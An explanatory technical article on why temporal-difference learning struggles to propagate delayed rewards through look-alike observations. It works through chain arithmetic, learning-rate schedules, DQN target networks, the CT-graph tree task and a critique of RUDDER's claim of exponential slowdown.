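# Why temporal-difference learning struggles to carry delayed reward back through look-alike observations

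## Value learning, hidden states and the decision-tree task

Temporal-difference (TD) learning has long been one of the most widely used methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error from rewards instead of worked examples. The agent estimates how much reward lies ahead, and after each step it corrects the estimate it made one step earlier.

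Temporal-difference (TD) learning struggles when a reward comes long after the choice that led to it and the observations in between look alike. For example, a driver delivering a parcel turns left at a crossing, passes a long row of parked cars, and learns only at the end of the trip whether the turn was correct. Parked cars look much the same on either road, so the view halfway along doesn't show which way the driver turned. A human driver would remember, but a program that acts only on its current view has no record of the turn and still has to connect it with the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Modulated Hebbian plus Q Network Architecture* (Ladosz, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues, 2020) introduces the problem with a similar drive, in which crossings and buildings are useful landmarks, parked cars are not, and the reward comes on delivery.

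The drive is hard to learn from because the reward comes long after the turn and the road in between looks the same whichever way the driver went. Delay by itself slows TD learning, while look-alike observations can remove the information it depends on. We need some definitions to separate these two problems.

### What an action is worth

Time runs in steps. At each step the agent is in some state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r (usually zero) and arrives in a next state s′. One run from start to finish is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onward, with later rewards counting for less:

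G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives on the hundredth step adds about 0.37 to the return. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) calls 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, which is 100 steps here. Rewards that arrive well after this horizon add little to the return.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The action value Q(s, a) is the agent's expected return if it takes action a in state s and follows a given policy from then on. The state value V(s) is the expected return if the policy chooses the first action too. An agent with correct action values for the best possible policy would not need to plan, because it could simply take the action with the highest value in its current state.

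In practice the agent has to estimate these values from experience. The most direct way is to wait and see. Monte Carlo learning runs the episode to its end, adds up the rewards that came, and moves the estimate part of the way towards that sum:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[G − V(s)]

Here α, the step size, sets how far the estimate moves. TD learning does not wait for G. One step later it already has a reward r and an estimate for the new state, and it uses those instead:

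V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The quantity in brackets, the TD error, is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step, minus the estimate for the present one. Using the learner's own later estimate in place of future rewards is called bootstrapping.

Sutton and Barto's textbook explains the difference in its chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* with another drive, from the office to home. The driver expects a 30-minute trip. Rain raises the predicted total to 40 minutes, a clear highway lowers it to 35, a slow truck on the secondary road raises it to 40 again, and the trip takes 43. When leaving the highway, the driver expected 15 more minutes but needed 23. Monte Carlo learning updates that estimate using the whole 8-minute error, but only once the driver is home. TD learning can update it as soon as the driver is behind the truck, using an error of 5 minutes, because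 10 minutes have passed and the driver now expects 10 more, which makes 20 instead of 15.

The missing 3 minutes appear as the TD error at the next stage of the trip. In general, as long as the estimates stay fixed during an episode, the Monte Carlo error at any step equals the discounted sum of the TD errors from that step on. One-step TD learning updates each state using only the error that arises immediately after it, so these 3 minutes reach the highway-exit estimate on some later trip, through the corrected estimate for the secondary road.

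There are good reasons to accept that delay. A driver who has sat in a traffic jam for 25 minutes and expects another 25 can revise the original 30-minute estimate without waiting to get home. TD learning also tends to use limited data well. On a standard test, a random walk over five states, it had consistently smaller errors than Monte Carlo learning when both methods were trained repeatedly on the same episodes.

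A small example from the same literature shows what that advantage depends on. Suppose the data consist of eight episodes. Seven start in state B and stop at once, six with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0. The eighth starts in A, moves to B without reward, and stops with 0. Six of the eight visits to B ended with a reward of 1, so 3/4 is a sensible value for B. Monte Carlo learning gives A a value of 0, the only return observed after it. Without discounting, TD learning repeated over these episodes until the estimates settle gives A a value of 3/4, because A leads to B and B is worth 3/4. The TD answer should predict future episodes better if B is the same situation however the agent got there. If the B that follows A only looks like the other Bs, the Monte Carlo answer could easily be better.

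### From Q-learning to DQN

The puzzle only involves prediction. For choosing actions, the classic TD method is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. It applies the same kind of correction to action values:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The update therefore credits the current action with the estimated value of the best next action, even if the agent was exploring and took a different one.

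Correcting estimates with other estimates can lead to the correct values, because the rewards add real information and repetition reduces the effect of the initial guesses. The optimal values are the only ones that satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, which sets each value equal to the immediate reward plus γ times the expected best value at the next step. Replacing every estimate with the value this equation prescribes multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

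Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that Q-learning's estimates, learned from experience alone, converge with probability 1 to the optimal action values under certain conditions. The world must be finite, and what happens next must depend only on the present state and action. The learner must store a separate value for each pair of state and action in a look-up table, shrink its step sizes at a suitable rate, and keep trying every action in every state forever. If a learner mistakes one row of parked cars for another, what happens next no longer depends only on the state it perceives and the action it takes. A neural network violates the look-up table condition, and Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly with other representations.

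DQN, short for deep Q-network, replaces the table with a neural network. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues introduced it in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), where it learned Atari 2600 games from raw pixels. The network takes in images and outputs one value per action. Its inner layers turn the image into features, patterns of activity from which the last layer computes the action values, and training adjusts all the layers to reduce the squared TD error. While it plays, the agent stores its transitions (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay memory and trains on small random samples from it. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports a severe drop in performance without the replay. The 2015 version added a target network, a copy of the main network that supplies the value of the next step and is updated only at intervals, so that the target does not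 shift with every update to the main network. The input is a stack of the last four frames because, as Bista (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, a single frame does not show velocity. DQN still uses the one-step TD target of Q-learning.

### When the view does not give away the state

The proviso in the puzzle about A and B is called the Markov property. A problem is Markov if the present state contains everything about the past that still affects the future. The standard model with this property is the Markov decision process, or MDP. "State" here means the agent's true situation in the task, while an observation is what the environment shows the agent. If the observation leaves out something that matters, the problem is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. State aliasing occurs when different states produce the same input to the learner.

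Frame stacking remedies mild aliasing. One frame of the video game Pong shows the ball's position but not its direction, and four frames show both. The driver among the parked cars would need a stack that reaches back to the crossing.

Ladosz and colleagues call an observation "confounding" when it occurs in several different states, as the parked cars do, and so does not reveal which state the agent is in. A hidden confounder in causal inference is different. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) study hidden confounders in logged data in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they are unrecorded factors that influence a demonstrator's actions as well as the rewards and next states. One example is the opponent's position in recordings of Pong that mask the opponent.

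### The configurable tree graph

Video games are awkward for studying these problems because nobody can say exactly how much a given game's screen hides, how rare its rewards are, or what the best policy would score. *The configurable tree graph (CT-graph)* (Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues, 2023) describes an artificial task in which the experimenter sets or can calculate all of these. Ladosz and colleagues had run their tests on it three years earlier. The task is based partly on the T-maze of animal psychology, where a rat walks down a corridor, turns left or right at the end, and either finds food or doesn't. The CT-graph joins many such junctions into a tree with corridors of variable length.

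Every state belongs to one of five types.

- Home is where each episode starts. Any action leads on to the first wait state.
- In a wait state only the wait action is safe. It moves the agent on with probability 1 − p and leaves it in the same place with probability p. Any other action leads to the fail state.
- In a decision state the path splits into b branches, and b different actions each select one of them. The wait action leads to the fail state.
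- An end state is a leaf of the tree. A tree of depth d has b^d of them, and in the basic version exactly one pays a reward of 1.
- The fail state ends the episode, normally with a reward of 0, and sends the agent back home.

The depth d is the number of decisions between home and an end, and a wait state comes before and after each decision. With two branches and depth 2, there are sixteen states: home, fail, seven wait states, three decision states and four ends. The agent cannot go back up the tree, so a wrong turn at the first decision puts the reward out of reach for the rest of the episode, though the agent can still wait correctly and reach an end with no reward.

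In the driving example, decision states are crossings and wait states are the stretches lined with parked cars. The correct action on those stretches is always the same, whatever the driver did at the crossing.

The agent observes 12-by-12-pixel images. The environment makes them by enlarging and rotating random 4-by-4 patterns with three brightness levels. At each step, it randomly draws an image from the set for the agent's current type of state and adds fresh noise and a slight rotation. These sets determine how much the agent can tell about its position.

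When each state has its own image, the task is an ordinary MDP. In what Soltoggio and colleagues call the surjective version, each type of state has a single image, so all wait states look alike and so do all decision states. In the confounding version, the decision states still share one image, but wait states show images from a large shared pool, for example of 100. The agent then sees changing images that carry no information about which branch it is on.

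Experimenters can also mix these settings. One mixture is especially useful for judging TD learning: each decision state has its own image, and only the wait states look alike. An agent without memory could behave perfectly here by waiting at every wait image and making the correct turn at each decision image. If it fails to learn this, the problem is how it learns, because it can represent the policy it needs. If both decision states along a path instead show the same image, a memoryless agent cannot reliably turn left at one and right at the other. Under any learning rule, the best it can do is choose left or right with equal probability at each, which succeeds one time in four.

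The wait probability p controls how far the reward lies from the decisions. An agent that never fails needs on average

(d + 1)/(1 − p) + d + 1

steps to reach an end. The path contains d + 1 wait states, each of which lasts 1/(1 − p) steps on average, and the remaining d + 1 steps are the one at home and one for each decision. With d = 2 and p = 0.9 the average is 33 steps. With p = 0.99 it is 303. In both cases only two of those steps have any bearing on which end the agent reaches.

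Random waiting also stops an agent from relying on a memorised sequence of actions. When p = 0 and d = 2, every complete run takes exactly six steps, so an agent could learn the six correct actions and ignore the images. When p > 0, corridor lengths vary between episodes, so the agent can't tell where it is by counting steps and has to recognise decision states from their images.

The task is a limited model of other problems. It has a single best path and no way to recover from a mistake, whereas many real problems have several good routes. Its images don't meaningfully resemble one another, so a network gains little from its ability to generalise across similar scenes. Soltoggio and colleagues acknowledge both points, and add that results are comparable only between identical configurations. Researchers still use the task. Nath, D'Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How to Find and Reuse Policies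 for Continuous Adaptation*, trained agents on a curriculum of 28 CT-graph tasks. Agents that learned each task from scratch averaged 0.22 over training, on a scale from 0 to 1, while a method that reused policies from earlier tasks averaged 0.94.

### Random, navigation and optimal policies

How often does an agent come across the reward before it has learned anything? Under a random policy it picks each of the b + 1 actions equally often. To get through a wait state it has to keep picking the wait action until the environment lets it move on, and the chance of that, summed over all possible lengths of the wait, is (1 − p)/(b + 1 − p). At each decision it picks the right branch with probability 1/(b + 1). Multiplying over the d + 1 wait states and d decisions gives the chance of finding the reward in one episode:

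(b + 1) × [(1 − p)/((b + 1)(b + 1 − p))]^(d+1)

For b = 2, d = 2 and p = 0.9 this comes to 1 in 83,349. Nearly all of the difficulty comes from the wait states. A random agent gets through one with probability 1/21 and through all three with probability 1/9,261, while its chance of making two correct turns is 1/9. Most episodes end almost at once, and the average random episode on this graph lasts about two and a half steps.

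Soltoggio and colleagues compare the random policy with two better ones. An agent with a navigation policy has learned to avoid the fail state by waiting in wait states and picking a branch in decision states. It reaches an end every time, but because it picks branches at random, it finds the reward with probability 1/b^d. An agent with an optimal policy also picks the correct branch at each decision, so it collects the reward in every episode. The table shows the values these formulas give for trees with two branches at each decision.

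| Depth d | Wait probability p | Mean steps to an end | Chance of reward, random policy | Chance of reward, navigation policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 in 27 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 1 in 243 | 1 in 4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 9 | 1 in 1,125 | 1 in 4 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 33 | 1 in 83,349 | 1 in 4 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 303 | 1 in 73,085,409 | 1 in 4 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 55 | 1 in 330,812,181 | 1 in 16 |

(For the second row Soltoggio and colleagues print 1 in 32, which must be a slip, since their own formula gives 1 in 243.)

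Longer waits make the reward much rarer for an agent that acts at random, but not for one that already navigates to an end of the tree in every episode. This helps separate two reasons why an agent might do badly. An agent that scores close to zero may not have met the reward often enough to learn from it, which is a problem of exploration. An agent that reaches an end in every episode and turns at random does not have that problem. On a depth-2 tree it collects the reward in a quarter of its episodes, and a systematic search through the four ends would find the right one in two and a half episodes on average. If its score still stays near 1/b^d, as the behaviour that Ladosz and colleagues describe for DQN on a two-decision graph would suggest, then a shortage of rewards is a poor explanation, because the agent has plenty of successes to learn from but is failing to connect them with its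 turns.

An agent could plausibly get this far and no further. The wait action is correct in every wait state on every branch, so confusing one wait state with another does no harm there, and what the agent learns in one corridor applies in all the others. To choose a turn, however, the agent has to distinguish what followed a left turn from what followed a right one.

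## How slowly a delayed reward travels back when every state is distinct

Suppose every stretch of road in the delivery example had its own numbered sign. The driver would always know which road the van was on, and the only remaining difficulty would be the delay in the reward. We can use a simple chain of states to work out how much that delay slows learning.

### A chain with one reward at the end

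An agent walks through a fixed sequence of distinct states and receives a reward of 1 on the last step. It has no choices to make, nothing is random and there is no discounting, so the true value of every state is 1. All the value estimates start at 0. After each step, the agent makes a one-step TD update with a constant learning rate α.

Number the states by their distance from the reward, so that state 1 is the last one before it, and write V(j, N) for the estimate of state j after N episodes. In each episode the agent passes state j before it gets to state j − 1. The update of state j therefore uses the estimate that state j − 1 had at the end of the previous episode:

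V(j, N + 1) = (1 − α) V(j, N) + α V(j − 1, N)

Setting V(0, N) = 1 stands in for the reward. Coin tosses follow the same equation. Take a coin that lands heads with probability α. There are two ways to have at least j heads after N + 1 tosses: the last toss is tails and the first N already gave j heads, or the last toss is heads and the first N gave at least j − 1. So

V(j, N) = P(Binomial(N, α) ≥ j)

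The reward travels back as if each episode moved it one more step with probability α, so moving it back j steps would take j/α episodes on average.

With α = 0.1, the state ten steps from the reward first changes in episode 10, when its value becomes 0.1¹⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰. Later updates are much larger. They peak at about 0.014 around episode 90, some 140 million times the first update, and the estimate passes half its true value in episode 97. The state thirty steps from the reward starts from 10⁻³⁰ and reaches half its true value after about 300 episodes, so tripling the delay roughly triples the number of episodes needed.

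The delay j in this formula counts distinct states, which can be far fewer than the steps the agent takes. In the tree task of Soltoggio and colleagues, an agent can spend many steps in the same wait state. If every state has its own image and there is no discounting, each extra step of waiting compares the state's value estimate with itself, so the TD error is zero and the estimate doesn't change. Only the step out of the wait state passes value back. A depth-2 run that lasts 303 steps therefore has six links between home and the reward.

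The same arithmetic gives a baseline for the agent that always reaches an end but turns at random. Four links connect the reward to the first decision. The agent crosses the two nearest the reward in a quarter of its episodes and the other two in half of them. With α = 0.1 and a separate table entry for each state and action, the value of the correct first turn reaches half its true level after about 110 episodes, whether the run lasts 6 steps or 303. An agent that can tell every state apart should have little trouble with this tree once it can navigate.

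### Learning rates that shrink too fast

With a constant learning rate α, the estimates never settle when rewards or transitions are random, because each new target moves the estimate the same fraction of the way toward it. If the targets are independent and have variance σ², the estimate ends up with a variance of σ²α/(2 − α), which is σ²/19 at α = 0.1. Halving α roughly halves this variance but doubles the time a reward takes to travel back.

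One way to remove the noise is to use a rate of 1/n for the nth update, which makes each estimate the average of all its targets so far. This rate satisfies the conditions under which Watkins and Dayan proved convergence, but it is extremely slow on the chain. Toss n lands heads with probability 1/n, so the expected number of heads after N tosses is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, which grows only like the logarithm of N. This sum reaches 10 after 12,367 episodes, and the estimate for state 10 passes the halfway point after about 8,700. Each further step of delay multiplies the required number of episodes by about 2.7.

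The reward travels back slowly because a plain average includes every old target. The first target for state 2 is 0, because state 1's estimate is still 0, and that target still has a weight of 1/N after N updates. State 3's average includes targets that contain this error, as well as its own early zeros. By state 10, the errors from out-of-date targets have built up over nine steps.

The table shows how many episodes pass before the learning rates add up to j, which is roughly when the reward reaches state j.

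| Distance from reward, j | Constant rate 0.1 | Rate 1/n^0.8 | Rate 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | about 200 | 12,367 |
| 20 | 200 | about 2,800 | about 272 million |
| 30 | 300 | about 15,500 | about 6 trillion |

In *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, Even-Dar and Mansour (2003) proved a general version of this contrast for discounted problems, where the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) corresponds to the delay. With a learning rate of 1/n, the time Q-learning needs can grow exponentially with the horizon, and they gave a simple example where it does. With a learning rate of 1/n^ω, for ω between 1/2 and 1, the time grows only polynomially.

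*Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* (Wainwright, 2019) reports their result and shows where the exponential comes from. With a learning rate of 1/n, the part of the error bound due to the initial guesses shrinks like n^−(1−γ). In the simplest case, a single state always leads back to itself without reward, and its estimated value starts at 1 instead of the correct 0. At γ = 0.99, the error after n updates is about n^−0.01, so halving the initial error takes about 2¹⁰⁰ updates.

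A small change to the formula can fix this. Wainwright analyses the rate 1/(1 + (1 − γ)n), which also eventually falls off like 1/n but starts near 1 and stays high for about one effective horizon. At γ = 0.99, these rates add up to 10 after 11 updates and to 300 after about 1,900. With this rate, the worst-case bound on the number of updates grows with the fifth power of the horizon. In simulations of a hard five-state problem, the measured growth was close to the fourth power, so doubling the horizon required about sixteen times as many updates. That growth is still steep, but the count includes updates needed to average out noise, which the chain doesn't have.

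*Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LD2Z learning rate and its generalization* (2026) argues that standard learning-rate schedules cause either a lasting bias or very slow convergence. It analyses a rate that falls linearly from η to zero over a planned number of updates. On the chain, these rates sum to η/2 times the number of episodes, so the time to carry a reward back is again proportional to the delay.

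### Does TD need exponentially many updates?

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) makes a stronger, well-known claim that the number of updates TD needs is exponential in the delay. This claim, based on the paper's Theorem A8, is part of its case for a method that moves a late reward to the earlier steps that helped to earn it.

The theorem assumes that all estimates start at zero and that the only reward, r, comes at the end. The estimate i steps before the final one then receives its first update, of size α^(i+1) r, in episode i at the earliest. (Here i = 0 is the final state-action pair, so i + 1 is the chain's j.) The second part concerns eligibility traces, decaying records of recent states and actions that let a later reward update them directly. With a trace parameter λ below 1, the share of the reward that reaches back k steps is (γλ)^k. With γ = 1 (no discounting)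 and λ = 0.9, this share is 35% at 10 steps back and 4% at 30.

Both statements are correct, but they don't imply that learning takes exponentially many updates. The theorem describes the first update, which is a very poor guide to the learning time on the chain. At a distance of ten steps, the first update has a size of 10⁻¹⁰, yet the estimate reaches half its correct value fewer than ninety episodes later. The theorem's limit on when the first update can happen is also only linear in the delay.

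Arjona-Medina and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They write that learning along a fixed path at a fixed rate is "superquadratic", which is slow but not exponential, and that they mean the general case, where the agent follows random paths. We can model this by replacing each state of the chain with a layer of W states and picking one of them at random at every step. The agent then visits any particular state in one episode out of W. The probability of heads drops from α to α/W, so the average estimate needs about jW/α episodes. With five states per layer, ten steps of delay take 500 episodes instead of 100, and the number of episodes is still proportional to the delay.

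Learning time does become exponential if the number of distinct states also grows exponentially. In a tree that splits in two at each of D steps and whose branches never rejoin, the agent reaches any one leaf in only one episode out of 2^D. Random paths are therefore a problem when they rarely rejoin. Theorem A8 doesn't include this condition, and its proof doesn't use it.

The experiments are a better test than the theorem. In a task called The Choice, the agent's first action puts it on one of two branches that never meet. It then moves at random between "charged" and "neutral" states and receives a single reward at the end, which depends on how often it was in a charged state. These random contributions cancel out on average, which leaves a bonus for one of the two first actions. The agent has to detect that bonus despite the noise. The table gives the mean number of episodes this took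 over 100 runs. Q(λ) is Q-learning with eligibility traces, with λ = 0.9.

| Delay | Q(λ) | Monte Carlo | RUDDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66,141 | 10,921 | 3,520 |
| 15 | 115,352 | 17,103 | 3,062 |
| 20 | 171,572 | 22,911 | 3,814 |
| 25 | 234,912 | 39,772 | 4,112 |
| 30 | 305,894 | 41,922 | 3,667 |
| 35 | 383,422 | 50,464 | 3,850 |

At a delay of 40 steps, Q(λ) needed 466,531 episodes and Monte Carlo needed 56,945. Q(λ)'s learning times fit a power law with an exponent of about 1.4 much better than exponential growth, which would multiply the learning time by the same factor for every ten steps of added delay. The factor was 2.6 from 10 to 20 steps, 1.8 from 20 to 30, and 1.5 from 30 to 40. Had it stayed at 2.6, Q(λ) would have needed about 1.15 million episodes at a delay of 40.

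Monte Carlo learning was six to eight times faster than Q(λ) here, even though the task was designed to expose Monte Carlo's weakness, which is variance. The variance arises because each estimate has to average over all the chance events that come after it. According to the paper's Theorem A10, the number of estimates that a late chance event disturbs grows exponentially with the delay at first and linearly later on.

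The second task, Trace-Back, takes place on a grid. An agent that goes up on its first move and right on its second loses 50 points at once and gains 150 at the end of the episode. Any other opening earns 50 points at once and nothing later. The remaining moves are random and do not affect the reward. The better opening earns 100 fewer points at first, so the agent will prefer it only after carrying back more than two thirds of the delayed 150 points.

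The researchers compared RUDDER with Q(λ), with SARSA(λ), which bootstraps from the action the agent actually takes next, and with three older techniques that add hints to the reward, each tested in three versions. The entries are mean numbers of episodes over 100 runs, with ranges where there were several versions.

| Method | Delay 6 | Delay 10 | Delay 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q(λ) | 14,720 | 44,017 | 186,874 |
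| SARSA(λ) | 8,682 | 48,158 | 273,061 |
| Reward shaping | 11,397–14,686 | 37,033–46,707 | 170,455–189,870 |
| Look-ahead advice | 12,623–16,050 | 43,089–50,340 | 181,974–210,030 |
| Look-back advice | 4,036–6,074 | 10,982–21,715 | 35,852–113,873 |
| RUDDER | 727–996 | 906–1,186 | 1,049–1,159 |

For Q(λ), doubling the delay from 10 to 20 multiplied the learning time by 4.2, so the growth is close to quadratic. Increasing the delay from 10 to 15 multiplied the learning time by 2.4, but going from 15 to 20 multiplied it by only 1.7. Learning time grew faster for SARSA(λ), but its growth factors also fell. Some of this growth has little to do with TD itself, because the researchers enlarged the grid along with the delay. A random walk on a grid also spreads over a number of cells roughly proportional to the steps taken, so the layers in the chain argument get wider as the delay grows. This widening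 is enough to make learning time grow roughly quadratically.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues, however, describe RUDDER as exponentially faster than the other methods on Trace-Back, and exponentially faster than Q(λ) on both The Choice and a third task, where an agent has to defuse a bomb before running away from it. Their tables show a large and growing advantage: on The Choice, RUDDER was 19 times faster than Q(λ) at a delay of 10 and 100 times faster at 35. But RUDDER's learning time hardly changed, so the advantage grew at the same polynomial rate as Q(λ)'s learning time. Delays of up to 40 steps don't show what would happen at 400, but these two tables give no evidence of exponential growth.

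The traces helped Q(λ) less than one might expect because few lasted long enough to link the end of an episode with its beginning. These tests used Watkins's version, which erases the trace whenever the agent takes an action other than the one it currently rates highest, and this agent explored on a fifth of its steps.

### Discounting and the target network

With discounting at γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that comes 300 steps later is worth 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. On the chain, discounting doesn't change the number of episodes needed, because each estimate approaches its smaller true value at the same relative speed. But it does shrink the action gap, the difference between the estimated values of two actions. If the right action leads to the reward and the wrong one to nothing, the gap is only about 0.05, and errors of that size in a neural network's output can reverse the ranking.

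Arjona-Medina and colleagues leave discounting out of their analysis for a related reason. Discounting greatly reduces the difficulties that delayed rewards cause, but it does so by making those rewards matter less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 in 300 steps is worth about 0.05 now, so an agent that maximizes discounted return should take an immediate reward of 0.06 instead.

The loss is milder in the tree task because the waits vary in length, and rewards that follow short waits keep most of their value. With a wait probability of 0.99, the reward arrives about 200 steps after the first decision on average. The correct first turn, followed by correct actions, is then worth 0.25, compared with 0.13 for a fixed delay of the same length. Discounting at this rate weakens the learning signal, but a gap of 0.25 should still be learnable.

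DQN's target network, the frozen copy that supplies the value of the next state, is a more serious obstacle. Suppose the network behaves like a table, so that updating one state's value doesn't change the others, and that all values start at zero. Until the first refresh, only the value of the state next to the reward can change, because every other state has a target of zero. After the refresh, the copy contains that value, so the preceding state's value can start to change. Value moves back one step per refresh, however long the agent trains between refreshes.

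The frozen copy also undoes the shortcut through the wait states. A step of waiting now compares the current estimate with an older, lower one instead of with itself, and so pulls the current estimate down. After k refreshes, the estimates can include only rewards that arrive within k + 1 steps, counting every step of waiting. A delay of 300 steps therefore takes about 300 refreshes, even in the tree. With γ = 0.99 it takes roughly half as many, because most of the discounted value comes from runs with short waits.

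The total training time depends on the refresh interval. If the agent refreshes the copy every 10,000 training updates, a common setting for DQN, 300 refreshes take 3 million updates. At one update for every four steps in the environment, that comes to 12 million steps, or about 40,000 303-step runs through a tree.

With replay alone, a single successful episode could be enough in principle, because the agent can train on it repeatedly. On a chain of 300 distinct states with α = 0.1, drawing stored transitions at random carries the reward to the far end after about 900,000 draws, or 28,000 training updates with 32 transitions each. The target network makes the targets steadier but raises the number of updates to 3 million, about a hundred times as many.

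A neural network, unlike a table, can generalize between similar states. As Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out, this lets it bridge a long delay if early states resemble the ones just before a reward, because it will predict a high value for both. Value can then jump back many steps at once. The images in the tree task are unrelated, so this helps little there.

### What TD gains when paths meet

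TD can still be a better choice than waiting for the full return, even though it carries reward back slowly. The slowness is largely a matter of computation, since stored data can go through the update rule as often as necessary. Once the updates have settled, TD's estimates can be far more accurate than those based on full returns.

*On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) illustrates this with a shop that tests 100 versions of a web page. Few visitors click through to the checkout page, and few of those buy anything. Monte Carlo learning estimates each version's value from that version's few sales alone. TD multiplies each version's click rate by the value of the checkout page, which it estimates from far more data because it pools the visitors from all 100 versions.

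They prove that, with enough data, the ratio of TD's mean squared error to Monte Carlo's equals a weighted average over later states. The quantity averaged is the fraction of all visits to a later state that had first passed through the starting state of interest. Later states get more weight if the agent is likely to visit them and they contribute more randomness. If one in five paths through each later state came from the starting state, TD's error is about a fifth of Monte Carlo's.

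A simulation with layers of five states, paths of up to 120 steps and 2,000 recorded paths matched the theory. TD's mean squared error for the value of a starting state was about 5 times smaller than Monte Carlo's. For the difference between two starting states, it was up to 100 times smaller. Monte Carlo's error in this difference grew in proportion to path length, while TD's stayed constant. Once two paths reach the same state, TD uses the same estimate for the rest of both. Any error in that estimate cancels in the subtraction, so only the steps before the paths meet add to the error.

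Choosing between two actions depends on this kind of difference, so the result favors TD wherever different choices soon lead to the same states. The gain shrinks the later the paths meet. In a second simulation, with paths of 20 steps, TD and Monte Carlo gave identical estimates when the paths met only at the end.

The tree task is an example of that unfavourable case. Its branches never rejoin, so when every state has its own image, no state reached after a left turn can also be reached after a right turn. TD therefore has no shared experience for comparing the two turns, and it still has to pass the reward back one step at a time.

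Sharing has the same caveat here as in the puzzle about A and B. Cheikhi and Russo note that TD is biased if visitors who saw one version of the web page are more likely than others to complete their purchase. TD would still give the checkout page one value, averaged over all its visitors, and pass that average back to every version of the web page.

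## What look-alike steps do to the value of an earlier decision

Like the checkout page, the parked cars in the delivery example get a single value, even though vans pass them on both the correct road and the wrong one. A small example shows how this shared value affects the choice at the crossing.

### One turn followed by identical views

At a decision point D, the agent turns left or right. Either way, it then passes through ten wait states that all show the same observation, W. The episode ends when it leaves the last one, with a reward of 1 if it turned left and 0 if it turned right. Ladosz and colleagues built a similar maze in Minecraft, where the corridor after the first junction looks exactly the same after either turn.

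Suppose that the agent turns left in a fixed share q of its episodes and stores one value, V(W), for everything that looks like W. With n wait states, it sees W n times per episode. After n − 1 of these views it sees W again and gets no reward, so the TD target is γV(W). After the last view the target is the reward itself, which averages q. The estimate stops drifting when it equals the average of its targets:

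V(W) = [(n − 1)γV(W) + q] / n

Solving for V(W) gives

V(W) = q / (1 + (n − 1)(1 − γ))

With n = 10, γ = 0.99 and equal numbers of left and right turns, V(W) is about 0.459. Both turns lead to W without an immediate reward, so both have the target γV(W), or about 0.454. Their true values are 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904 for left and 0 for right. TD learning therefore makes the action gap at D zero when it should be 0.904.

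More training doesn't change this, because both estimates have already reached their targets. Turning left more often doesn't help either. At q = 0.95, TD assigns both turns a value of 0.863, so an agent that almost always turned left would rate a right turn just as highly.

On the last step, the TD error is about +0.541 after a left turn and −0.459 after a right turn. One-step TD applies both errors to W, so no update relates the reward to the turn. The two errors nearly cancel, and the small positive remainder offsets the nine slightly negative errors that arise when one view of W follows another.

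The value 0.459 is fairly accurate for W, because twenty different states produce that observation, ten on each road, and their true values average 0.478. The problem arises at D, where TD uses an average over both roads as the value of each.

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, proved that this averaging is general. They considered a learner that treats observations as if they were states, follows a fixed policy and keeps returning to every state. With suitably shrinking learning rates, its one-step TD estimates converge with probability 1 to the solution of

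V(X) = Σₛ P(s | X) [R(s) + γ Σ P(X′ | s) V(X′)]

Here P(s | X) is the share of visits to observation X in which the true state is s, R(s) is the expected reward there, and the inner sum runs over the possible next observations X′. The learner behaves as if X were a single state whose rewards and transitions are the averages over all the states that look like X.

An example from Richard Sutton illustrates the result and is almost the same as the left-right task. Two distinguishable observations lead to the same third observation. A payoff of 2 reliably follows one of them but not the other, yet one-step TD gives both the same value.

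Their result for Q-learning has the same form, with a maximum over the next actions. One of Q-learning's main attractions is that the agent's behaviour during learning doesn't affect the final values, as long as it keeps trying every action. This no longer holds when states share an observation, because the final values then depend on how often the agent reaches each of those states, and so on how it behaved while learning. That is why q appears in the value of W.

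### Aliasing can speed up the wrong answer

On the chain of distinct states, a long delay slowed learning, but the estimates still converged toward the correct values. When the steps look alike, the estimates quickly converge to incorrect values.

With a learning rate of 0.1 and all estimates starting at zero, the first successful episode raises V(W) to 0.1, and the next episode passes some of that back to D. The estimate for a left turn reaches half its final level after about 25 episodes. If the ten wait states on each road were all distinguishable, it would need about 210 episodes, because value would have to move back through them one at a time and the agent would be on the left road only half the time.

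Ladosz and colleagues describe confounding observations as breaking the propagation of TD errors. In this example, the value still travels back quickly because all the wait states share one entry, but it reaches both turns equally.

The number of shared steps makes little difference to that. The table shows the values at D for γ = 0.99 and q = 0.5.

| Wait states showing W | TD value of either turn | True value, left | True value, right |
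|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.495 | 0.990 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.454 | 0.904 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.249 | 0.366 | 0 |
| 300 | 0.124 | 0.049 | 0 |

A single shared step removes the gap in value between the correct and wrong turns, because the observation doesn't show which turn the agent took. With 300 shared steps, TD gives even the wrong turn a higher value than the correct turn's true value. W looks the same at every distance from the reward, so V(W) averages over those distances and discounts the reward less than the true value of the first wait state does.

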